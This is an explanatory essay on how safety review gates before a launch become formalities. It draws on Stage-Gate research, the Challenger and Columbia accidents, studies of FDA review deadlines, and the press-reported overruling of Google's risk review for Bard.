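# How AI deployment gates become formalities, and how to keep their verdicts tied to evidence

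## What a deployment gate is and when it has become a formality

A deployment gate is a review that an artificial intelligence (AI) system must pass before an organisation releases it or puts it to wider use. A company may run one before selling a new language model, and a hospital may run one before extending a diagnostic tool from a trial ward to all its other wards. The review is meant to make the decision to go ahead depend on evidence about whether the system is safe enough. Engineers, drug regulators and product managers have used similar reviews for decades, and some of them have complained for nearly as long about gates that stop nothing. A gate has become a formality when its verdict would be nearly the same whether the evidence was good or bad, even if people still hold the meetings and sign the forms.

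### From evidence to verdict

Suppose a company wants to release a new AI model in six weeks. Its testers gather evidence by measuring what the model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit software flaws, and by trying to break the safeguards meant to prevent misuse. Somebody then scores the results by comparing them with thresholds or by rating each kind of risk on a scale. A panel examines the scores and should also examine the results behind them. It estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and gives or recommends a verdict. The verdict goes to the decision owner, the person or body with the final say, who either accepts it or launches despite it, which is called an override.

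OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes a similar sequence. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews written reports, assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and advises the company's leaders on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the leaders can approve or reject the panel's recommendation. Other companies divide these powers differently. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, that approves model releases.

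The panel's verdict can be a pass, a conditional pass, a hold, or a refusal. Suppose the company's rules require outside testers to spend 200 hours attacking the safeguards. If they have done so and found no serious weakness, the panel can give a pass, and the company launches with no further work required. If they have logged only 120 hours a week before launch, the panel might give a conditional pass, which lets the model launch on schedule but requires the testers to finish the other 80 hours afterwards. Or it might impose a hold, which stops the launch until the testers have finished and reported. OpenAI (2025) described a similar power when it wrote that a committee of its board can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. If the testers have already found that a simple rewording defeats the safeguards, and the engineers have no fix, the panel can issue a refusal,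 and the system does not launch in its present form.

Waivers and exemptions also end in a launch, and people easily mistake them for passes. A waiver lets a system proceed without meeting a stated requirement. For example, somebody with authority accepts 120 of the required 200 hours, and the company never runs the other 80, whereas under a conditional pass it would still have to run them. An exemption takes the system out of the review altogether. Somebody decides, for instance, that the model is only a small update to one already on sale, and the panel never sees it. The labels matter when anyone counts verdicts, because a company that files its waivers as passes, or exempts its hardest cases, can truthfully report that every model it reviewed passed.

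### Cooper's gates, and his complaint about them

Robert G. Cooper, a Canadian business professor, did the most to shape the modern gate. He coined the term "Stage-Gate" for a way of managing new products, and it first appeared in print in 1988, but the practice is older. *The changing context of innovation management*, a critical review of the method by Trott, Baxter and colleagues, traces it to company practice from 1964 and to the phased reviews NASA used with its space contractors in the 1960s. NASA's version dealt mainly with engineering. Later versions brought in managers from marketing, manufacturing and other functions, and gave them explicit criteria for ending a project.

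Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model* divides a project into five stages, from concept to launch, with a gate before each. At each gate, the team presents deliverables that everyone knew about in advance. Senior managers use criteria to judge whether the project is ready for the next stage and whether it is worth the money. They then choose Go, Kill, Hold or Recycle (sending the team back to redo work). A deployment gate corresponds to the last of these gates, between testing and launch. Cooper designed his gates to protect a company's budget, but a deployment gate must also protect people outside the company, who take no part in the decision.

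Cooper himself has sharply criticized how firms use the method. In an article on overcrowded development pipelines, he wrote that "the Kill option is rarely exercised" and that in many firms he had investigated, nobody intended to kill a project once it was under way. In those firms, the gates after the first Go were progress meetings. He blamed company politics, pressure from executives, reluctance to write off money already spent, and sometimes the lack of any mechanism for stopping a project.

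His remedy is "gates with teeth", a phrase that also appears in Cooper (2008), in *Perspective*, among his proposals for better governance. Each gatekeeper scores the project on a scorecard, and the scores are shown on a screen so that the gatekeepers can debate their differences. A Go decision must also commit named people and funds. Because a firm has a limited number of people, managers who follow this rule soon reach a point where they cannot approve more projects. The commitment rule works less well for AI launches. By the time a finished model reaches its deployment gate, the company has spent most of the money, and approving one model does little to limit approval of the next. Stopping a launch therefore depends on the criteria and the people who apply them.

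The University at Buffalo's *Decision Gate 5*, a digest of findings on product development, summarises a survey of 105 business units. Some firms claimed to have gates, but these were "largely project review points", so projects rarely ended there. *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance* (Cooper and Edgett, 2012) reports a survey of 211 businesses. Nearly three-quarters had a formal process of some kind, but only 44.9% reported using theirs heavily. The figure was 60% among the best performers and 18.5% among the worst.

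These are firms' reports about themselves, including the ratings that sorted them into best and worst, and Cooper and Edgett had a commercial interest in the method. The survey is fair evidence that many managers admit to a process that exists mostly on paper, but much weaker evidence that neglecting the process caused the poor results. Others with less reason to promote the method describe something similar. Trott and colleagues accept that it has "ceremonial value" for senior managers but doubt its usefulness for running highly uncertain projects. The McKinsey consultants Gupta, Smits and Weig (2017) report in *Make milestones matter with ‘decision gates’* that staff see stage gates as "process formalities that lack teeth", because a gate rarely delays or halts funding, though they give no figures.

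Cooper's later advice makes him an awkward authority on safety reviews. In the 1990s, in *Perspective third-generation new product processes*, Cooper proposed "fuzzy gates" with conditional decisions to save time. Cooper and Zhao (2026) go further in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*. They complain that gates became rituals in which teams polished slide decks because getting through the gate counted as winning. They argue that gatekeepers should ask whether there is a good reason not to proceed and, if there isn't, give a "Conditional Go". This is reasonable for a commercial product, because customers quickly complain about a poor one and the firm corrects it. But the approach depends on failures doing little damage and being noticed quickly, and neither may be true of a system whose failure or misuse could cause severe harm.

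### Where the gate sits at an AI developer

At the companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", AI models, the gate is usually part of a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards or decisions. The first version from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI's framework bars the release of a model at its "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At its "Critical" threshold, the framework requires such safeguards during development too, so the gate can apply before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, names Astra as the company's first model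 to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the same month, argues that developers should document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. All of these are the companies' own statements of their rules, and the rules keep changing. Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is already numbered 3.4. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework as well.

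### Measuring a formality

"Lacks teeth" is a complaint, and it would help to have a measure. The natural one compares how often a gate passes safe systems with how often it passes unsafe ones:

P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe)

The numerator is the probability that the gate passes a safe system, and the denominator is the probability that it passes an unsafe one. A system is safe if its true risk is within what the rules allow, regardless of what anyone in the meeting believed. If the ratio is 1, the gate passes safe and unsafe systems equally often, so a pass is no evidence of safety. A gate is a formality when its ratio is close to 1. The higher the ratio, the stronger the evidence a pass provides that the system is safe.

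Suppose two gates each evaluate the same 100 systems, 10 of which are unsafe. Gate A passes 95% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones. Gate B passes 98% of the safe systems and 95% of the unsafe ones.

| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass, out of 90 | 85.5 | 88.2 |
| Unsafe systems that pass, out of 10 | 2 | 9.5 |
| Unsafe share of everything that passes | 2.3% | 9.7% |
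| P(pass \| safe) / P(pass \| unsafe) | 4.75 | 1.03 |

Before any review, a system picked at random had a 10% chance of being unsafe. After a pass from Gate A, the chance is 2.3%. After a pass from Gate B, it is 9.7%, so members learn almost nothing from the review. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a passed system is safe equal the odds before the review multiplied by the ratio. Here the odds start at 9 to 1. Gate A raises them to about 43 to 1, and Gate B to about 9.3 to 1.

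By the same rule, a gate's failure rate is not enough to judge the gate without knowing how many proposals would have succeeded with no selection. Cooper cites an estimate by the Product Development and Management Association that only one in four projects entering full development becomes a commercial success, and concludes that gate decisions are very often wrong. That may be true, but it depends on the proposals. If only one in twenty would have succeeded without selection, the gatekeepers improved the odds from 19 to 1 against success to 3 to 1 against, a ratio above 6, which is better than Gate A's. If one in four would have succeeded anyway, the gatekeepers did no better than choosing at random.

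A high pass rate does not prove that a gate is a formality either. Gate A passes 87.5 systems in 100 and Gate B 97.7, but pass rates depend on how many unsafe systems arrive as well as on the gate's rigour. If the teams facing Gate A knew its criteria and repaired their systems beforehand, so that only 1 in 100 arrived unsafe, Gate A would pass about 94 in 100 with its ratio unchanged. It might also deserve some credit for the repairs, if the teams made them because they expected a hold otherwise. Google describes testing and mitigation as work that it does before launch, so a high approval rate at its final review would be weak evidence either way. A low pass rate does not prove that a gate is rigorous, since a panel that tossed a coin would stop half of all launches and have a ratio of exactly 1. Estimating the ratio for a real gate requires good records of what happened to the unsafe systems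 that reached it.

A ratio near 1 can result from poor tests or from people overriding the results of good ones. If the testers cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one, even an honest panel will pass both at the same rate, and the remedy is better testing. Suppose instead that Gate A's panel stops the same systems as before, but the decision owner overrides half of those stops without regard to the reasons for them. The gate then lets through 97.5% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones, and the ratio falls from 4.75 to about 1.6. If the decision owner overrides nine in ten stops, the ratio falls to 1.08, and the gate is a formality even though the tests are as good as before.

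Verdicts of this second kind are political: they depend on rank, schedule and bargaining. A model may pass because a vice-president wants the launch, because the press event is on Tuesday, or because the security team gave way in return for more staff on the next model. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and a strict procedure doesn't always prevent it. The University at Buffalo digest describes a pharmaceutical company that had carefully staged decisions, rigorous reviews and strict timelines, yet its more skilful project champions still manoeuvred to keep their projects supported at every review. The company responded by putting "truth seekers", the more empirically minded managers, in charge of the early reviews and commercially minded "success seekers" in charge of the later ones. It reported that its productivity improved. A deployment gate comes late in development,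 so copying this arrangement directly would put success seekers in charge of it.

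## How a fixed launch date changes reviewers' verdicts

A verdict can become political even if nobody asks the reviewers for a favour. If an organisation fixes the launch date before collecting the evidence, the date alone changes the consequences of a hold and the time available for testing, and it can also change which side has to prove its case. Each change looks reasonable to the people making it, so they may not notice that the standard has changed.

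### From the announcement to the review

Companies have good reason to announce launch dates early, since customers need notice and sales staff have to book events. But a company that announces a date before the tests have run is betting that the results will be good, and once the date is public, moving it looks like failure. A status report published by SpaceRef describes this problem at NASA, the US space agency, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. NASA had publicly committed to meeting the accident investigators' recommendations. According to the report, backing away from such a target becomes "unpalatable", so officials relax the standard for meeting it. NASA's promises were about safety, so a public commitment can weaken standards even without a commercial motive.

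A deployment gate is one of the last steps before launch, so if the launch date is fixed, delays in earlier work reduce the time for testing. Suppose a developer plans four weeks of safety testing before a fixed launch, and training finishes three weeks late. The testers then have one week. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found the same pattern in the shuttle programme of 1985 and 1986. NASA had projected 24 flights a year by 1990 but strained to fly nine in 1985. Each group preparing a mission thought it had enough time, but late changes to cargo and crew caused delays that carried through to the last step, astronaut training. More than a fifth of the major changes came within five months of launch. If a change came late enough, extra staff could not make up the time, because each group needed the previous group's output before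 it could start. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield said that somebody would soon have had to "stand up" and ask for a delay because the crews would not be trained.

### The reviewer's threshold

Once the launch event is booked, everyone can see what a hold would disrupt, and the reviewer who orders one will soon have to explain why. The harm from a bad launch is uncertain and may come months later, when it may be hard to say whose judgement was at fault.

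A simple model shows how far this can move a verdict. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let p be the chance that the system fails seriously if it launches, and D the personal cost to the reviewer of holding it. Let B be the blame she would suffer if a failure were traced to her, and q the chance that someone traces it. Holding costs her D for certain. Passing costs her, on average, p × q × B. If she counts only her own costs, she passes the system when

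p < D/(qB)

With D = 1, q = 0.2 and B = 20, the reviewer passes any system whose chance of serious failure, p, is at most 0.25. If the organisation loses 1 from a delay and 100 from a serious failure, it should delay the launch whenever p is above 0.01. So she passes every system with p between 0.01 and 0.25, even though the organisation should stop them. If most unsafe systems fall in that range, the gate passes safe and unsafe systems at nearly the same rate and is a formality, even if the testers measured p exactly.

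A fixed launch date changes verdicts mainly by raising D as the date approaches. Three months before the launch, a hold may lead to an awkward meeting for the reviewer, say D = 0.2, which puts her threshold at 0.05. On the eve of the launch, it may lead to a public quarrel with a vice-president, say D = 3, which raises the threshold to 0.75, even though her evidence may be the same.

Few reviewers are this selfish. If the reviewer also cares about the failure itself, with a weight C that applies whether or not anyone blames her, the condition becomes p < D/(qB + C). With the original numbers, C would have to be 96 to bring her threshold down to the organisation's 0.01. Her conscience alone could therefore be enough, but only if it outweighed her fear of blame many times over. This calculation is also based on the assumption that a hold removes the danger. A hold achieves much less if the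 company would launch the same system unchanged a month later.

Remedies can be sorted by the term they change. All the rows below start from the original threshold of 0.25.

| Remedy | Term it changes | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the reviewer's career after a hold, and leave slack in the schedule | D falls from 1 to 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Record who passed the system and on what evidence | q rises from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.0625 |
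| Double the penalty for a careless pass | B rises from 20 to 40 | 0.125 |
| Protect the reviewer and also record the verdict | D = 0.2 and q = 0.8 | 0.0125 |
| Run better tests | The estimate of p | 0.25, unchanged |
| Fix the pass mark in advance | Replaces the reviewer's threshold with the organisation's | 0.01, if people score honestly |

Because q cannot exceed 1, better records alone cannot bring this reviewer's threshold below 0.05. Heavy penalties can make her too cautious. With D = 0.2, q = 0.8 and B = 200, she holds any launch above 0.00125, including many that the organisation should make. She would also have a strong reason to keep awkward results out of the file.

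### Who has to prove what

In the model, p is a known number, but in practice the panel has a range. Suppose the tests put p between 0.005 and 0.30, and the rule is to hold if p is above 0.01. If the team has to show that the system is safe, the panel holds, because p could be as high as 0.30. With the same evidence and the same limit, the panel passes the system if the objectors have to show that it is unsafe, because p could be as low as 0.005.

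The burden of proof can shift to objectors without anyone announcing it, as when a manager says "we launch on Tuesday unless you can show me a problem." After that, lost testing time favors launching, because less testing leaves a wider range of plausible risk estimates, which makes it harder for an objector to show that even the lower end is above the limit.

If the launch goes well, reviewers come to see the problem they accepted as normal. The next panel compares its results with the last launch when it should compare them with the original requirement. But a run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle had completed 24 flights before the Challenger disaster. A vehicle with a 1% chance of disaster on each flight will complete 24 flights in a row 79% of the time, and one with a 4% chance will do so 38% of the time.

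### Challenger: the constraint and its waivers

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol had built. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint, and the second was meant as a backup for the first.

The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings. The Rogers Commission reports that gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. In December 1982 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, formally accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint flexed under pressure. The joint therefore broke a NASA rule requiring redundancy, so headquarters approved a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight. Two NASA officials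 told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the man who signed it denied any connection.

From 1984, the O-rings that sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets came back damaged more often. Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches. A ring in a laboratory test had sealed with 0.095 inches missing, so managers approved flights with a safety margin of about 5%. In April 1985, a primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum. The ring had never sealed, and hot gas had begun to erode the backup ring.

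Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, then imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, the shuttle should not fly until somebody had solved the problem or had sound reasons to think it would not recur. Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. He told the Commission that a constraint obliged him to "address" the problem at each flight's readiness review, by showing that the latest damage was within the range seen before and that the earlier analysis still held. So he could lift the constraint he had imposed by pointing to previous damage. The constraint also covered only the nozzle joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that a failed prediction for one joint should have cast doubt on the similar prediction for the others. One of those other joints, a "field" joint between two segments of the booster, failed on Challenger.

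The senior officials who had to approve each launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still looking for a fix. When the Commission asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986. Mulloy called that entry an error and said it was why the constraint did not come up at Challenger's readiness review, but the main review had taken place on 15 January, eight days earlier.

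### The night before the launch

The cold had worried Thiokol's engineers for a year. On the coldest launch until then, in January 1985, the rubber rings were at 53°F, and more hot gas got past a primary ring than on any earlier flight. The joint had to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition. Thiokol tested how quickly the rubber sprang back after being squeezed. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

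At 12:36 p.m. on 27 January 1986, NASA called off that day's launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning, when the temperature was forecast to be about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers had one afternoon to prepare their case. In a teleconference that began at about 8:45 p.m., according to the Rogers Commission, Robert Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice. By then the review had produced a proper hold, with reasons, evidence and a condition for lifting it.

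The managers at Marshall attacked Thiokol's reasons for opposing the launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager there, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and that NASA might have to wait until April. He admitted saying something close to this, but did not believe that the people at Thiokol's plant in Utah had heard it.

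The managers had a technical point as well. Gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature could not be the only cause. When they asked the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, though he had been trying to get more data since October. Yet nobody asked those who favored launching to quantify their confidence in a launch at 26°F, far colder than any earlier shuttle launch.

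That night, the managers looked only at the flights with ring damage, which showed no obvious pattern with temperature. The Commission later added the undamaged flights. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer had damage, as did all four flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature had made no difference, the four coldest flights would all have been among the seven damaged ones about once in 300 times. The Commission chose its dividing line after the accident, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, but the managers could have made the same comparison without any new tests.

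Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer privately, but the break lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw they were getting nowhere. Jerry Mason, the senior vice-president, then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Its stated grounds were that the primary ring could withstand three times the worst erosion seen so far and that the backup would seal if the primary failed. NASA had warned in its official records for three years against relying on that backup.

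Lund later explained his reversal by saying that the burden of proof had changed. In earlier reviews Thiokol had defended its readiness to fly, but that evening, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Boisjoly said much the same. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that such a proof was impossible, since most of the joints did not fail even on Challenger.

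Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. He was thinking about blame, as the reviewer in the model does, and this made him argue for a hold. But Kilminster signed the company's recommendation to launch, and NASA staff told McDonald that it was not his concern. Late that night Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the official above him, knew before the launch that the contractor had first advised against it.

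### Did the managers know?

The simpler explanation is that the managers saw the danger and gave way to pressure. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the Rogers Commission's similar view that the accident was predictable and that managers who knew or should have known about the joints failed to prevent it. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position "in order to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol's booster contract was worth an estimated $800 million.

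Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, disputed this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that the rules and habits of the work had led them to disaster. In her account, engineers repeatedly found a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, analysed it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. After the shuttle flew safely, the widened limit became the starting point for the next analysis. She called this the "normalisation of deviance", in which people come to treat a departure from the design as normal because they have repeatedly examined and accepted it. She also described "structural secrecy", which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* explains as a lack of communication between the layers of NASA's administration.

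In the model's terms, the simpler account is that the managers accepted a high p because D was large, whereas Vaughan argues that they sincerely believed p was low. The difference matters for gate design because heavier penalties may deter a manager who knows he is gambling but do little to deter one who thinks the system is safe. A manager who thinks it is safe needs someone to show him the original requirement and how far practice has moved from it.

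Much of the Commission's evidence supports Vaughan's account of the years before the launch. The Commission found that Marshall's project managers believed they had ample margin, and letters written at the time support this. Aldrich testified that the booster project had not considered ring erosion an anomaly, so its staff did not log it in the reports that could have alerted him. In August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol managers briefed headquarters on every known case of erosion, which they probably would not have done if they had been knowingly hiding a lethal defect.

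Vaughan's account is less convincing about the last night. The engineers had not come to accept a launch at 26°F as normal. They had unanimously recommended against it, and the managers reversed them within half an hour with little new evidence. Vaughan replies that NASA's engineering culture required numbers, which the engineers did not have. That is true, but only those arguing against the launch had to meet that requirement. The testimony supports the view that years of accepted damage made the launch look defensible, and that the pressure of that evening determined who had to prove otherwise. Mason said that the remarks from Marshall made little difference to him, and he and Lund both remembered a calm discussion of the facts. People may be poor judges of what influenced them, so their testimony cannot settle the matter.

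### Columbia and the date on the screen saver

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven more astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the vehicle. Debris still damaged the shuttle on every flight. After the first one, in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. Over the next two decades, NASA staff came to treat foam strikes as damage to repair between flights. They called the strikes "in-family", meaning they had seen the problem before and believed they understood it.

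The investigators also traced the effect of a particular date. NASA planned to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. The station was over budget and behind schedule, and managers wanted to regain the trust of the White House and Congress. The date was realistic when they set it in 2001. By the late summer of 2002, delays had used up most of the slack, and NASA had to fit ten flights into less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the day. Managers trimmed tests, planned work over the holidays and arranged a third shift. In December 2002 they estimated that Node 2 would probably launch between 19 March and 19 April, but NASA did not change the official target.

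In October 2002, on shuttle flight STS-112, a piece of foam about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off the external tank and gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying this as an "in-flight anomaly", which meant somebody had to solve the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. NASA had given that label to every earlier loss it knew of from that part of the tank. This time the programme's managers assigned an "action" instead, with a report due on 5 December, although the next shuttle was to fly on 10 November. They later let the due date slip past Columbia's flight as well. Their decision was in effect a conditional pass, with two launches scheduled before the work had to be finished.

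At the readiness review on 31 October, the manager of the tank project argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights and that the chance of losing more foam was no higher than before. NASA's safety office put the chance that the same area would not shed foam at 99%. The Board later counted seven losses in the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%. Two of these were found only when the Board asked for a search, but even without them the safety office's figure was far too high. Linda Ham, a senior shuttle manager, attended the review and raised no objection. In January, with Columbia in orbit, she wrote of the argument for flying, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". A pure normalisation account does not easily explain this, because at least one manager could see that the argument was weak once she looked at it again.

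The evidence that the fixed launch date affected decisions is good but indirect. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the date had influenced many decisions and "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. Delay also carried a real safety risk. If the November flight had slipped beyond early December, the space station crew would have exceeded the agreed limit of 180 days in orbit. Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, reports that Harold Gehman, the admiral who chaired the Board, said every manager denied feeling schedule pressure and every worker reported a lot of it. An organisation that checks for schedule pressure by asking its managers may therefore miss it.

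The Board used Vaughan's term for what had happened with the foam. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that she wrote most of another chapter of the same report, so the Board's use of her term supports her theory less than it appears to.

### Deadlines at the US drug regulator

Investigators study launches that ended in disaster but seldom study those that engineers opposed and that went well, so accident reports cannot show how often a deadline makes a verdict worse. Drug approvals come closer to allowing a comparison, because there are hundreds of verdicts and a record of what happened to each drug afterwards.

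Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency aims to decide most applications by a deadline, initially 12 months for ordinary drugs and six for urgent ones. The FDA can meet its deadline by refusing a drug or asking for more data, so its reviewers should feel less pressure to approve than reviewers facing a launch date, which can be met only if they approve.

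*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drug approvals bunched in the weeks before the review deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

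These estimates were very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, the rate for deadline drugs could be anywhere from about 2.6% to 36%. There were so few withdrawals that reclassifying a handful of drugs could change the result. FDA staff objected in the same journal that the data contained errors and did not support the conclusion. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected the data and defended their finding. In a larger analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline.

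Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) later found a smaller effect in the same direction. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, they followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved close to the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05).

This evidence doesn't prove that the deadline caused the harm. Drugs with ambiguous data take longer to argue over, so they may be more likely to reach a decision near the deadline, and they may cause more safety problems however long reviewers have. Downing and colleagues also found fewer safety events among drugs reviewed in under 200 days, which fits that explanation and suggests that speed itself is not the danger. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoid this problem by looking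 at when in the year drugs are approved. They found that approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved in those surges have more reported adverse effects. There is no obvious reason why difficult drugs would come due before a holiday. Overall, the evidence makes a moderate deadline effect likely, but the original figure of 5.5 is a poor guide to its size.

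### Reviewers who have already said yes

A reviewer at a late gate has often approved the same project at an earlier one. To hold the project now, she may have to admit she was wrong then, which adds to D. Psychologists call the tendency to keep backing a failing choice "escalation of commitment". It is closely related to the reluctance to write off spent money, which Cooper blamed for gates that never kill a project.

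The research began with Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's financial vice-president. Half of them chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, and the other half learned that a previous manager had chosen. All of them then read that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had made the first choice and then saw it fail gave that division about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave it averages of roughly $8 million to $9.5 million.

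The effect has not appeared reliably. In *Escalation: The Determinants of Commitment to a Chosen Course of Action*, Staw and Fox (1977) had students make decisions over several rounds, and the extra commitment did not last. In *Escalation Bias: Does It Extend to Marketing?*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) looked for the effect in marketing decisions and found little sign of it. However, in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) pooled decades of research and found that people who were personally responsible for the first decision tended to escalate more.

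Bank lending is closer to a launch decision than an experiment in which students divide imaginary money, because bankers make real decisions and have reputations to protect. In *Escalation at the Credit Window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks recognised more of their bad loans after senior managers had left. Weak banks may also lose their managers for other reasons, so the departures need not have caused the write-offs. But the result is consistent with new managers being able to admit that a loan is bad without admitting a mistake of their own.

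## Launch pressure at AI companies from 2023 to 2026

Most of what outsiders know about launch pressure at AI companies comes from employees who talked to reporters, usually anonymously, and from the companies' replies. The AI cases are weaker evidence than Challenger or Columbia, even where several people tell the same story, because reporters rely on what people choose to tell them, while the Rogers Commission could call managers to testify and read their memos.

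Press accounts also tend to merge three claims. The mildest is that testers had less time than before. A more serious one is that the evidence got worse, because the tests missed something important or covered a different version of the system. The most serious is that the evidence was adequate and somebody passed the system regardless of what it showed. A company that tests more efficiently can cut testing time without harming the evidence, and evidence can get worse on an unchanged schedule if models become harder to test. Worse evidence and ignored evidence both bring a gate closer to a formality, but shorter testing does so only if it leads to one of them.

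### Bard and the overruled risk review

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The next month Google's leaders declared a "code red" and, according to HR Reporter's *Google workers question ethics of Bard chatbot*, changed the company's appetite for risk. The gate for Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, was a risk evaluation by the company's responsible innovation group. This gate was already weak. Two employees told Bloomberg, according to Futurism, that ethics reviews at Google were almost entirely voluntary outside delicate areas such as biometrics.

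Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called the group together that December and told them they might have to accept compromises to speed up the launch. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation that appeared in Insurance Journal, quotes her as saying that "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias in its products, did not have to reach 99% and that 80% or 85% might be enough for a launch. She told the reviewers this about three months before they delivered their evaluation.

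In February 2023 a Google employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. In March, members of Gennai's team submitted an evaluation stating that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards and called it an experiment.

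Later accounts often say that Gennai rewrote the review. That version comes from a New York Times article. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (Grant and Weise, 2023) reported that two reviewers had recommended blocking Bard's release, and that Gennai had removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the list. She also said that the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She told Bloomberg that senior leaders from other groups had shared in the decision, according to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a “Pathological Liar”*. 9to5Google quotes a Google spokesperson saying that the company was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles.

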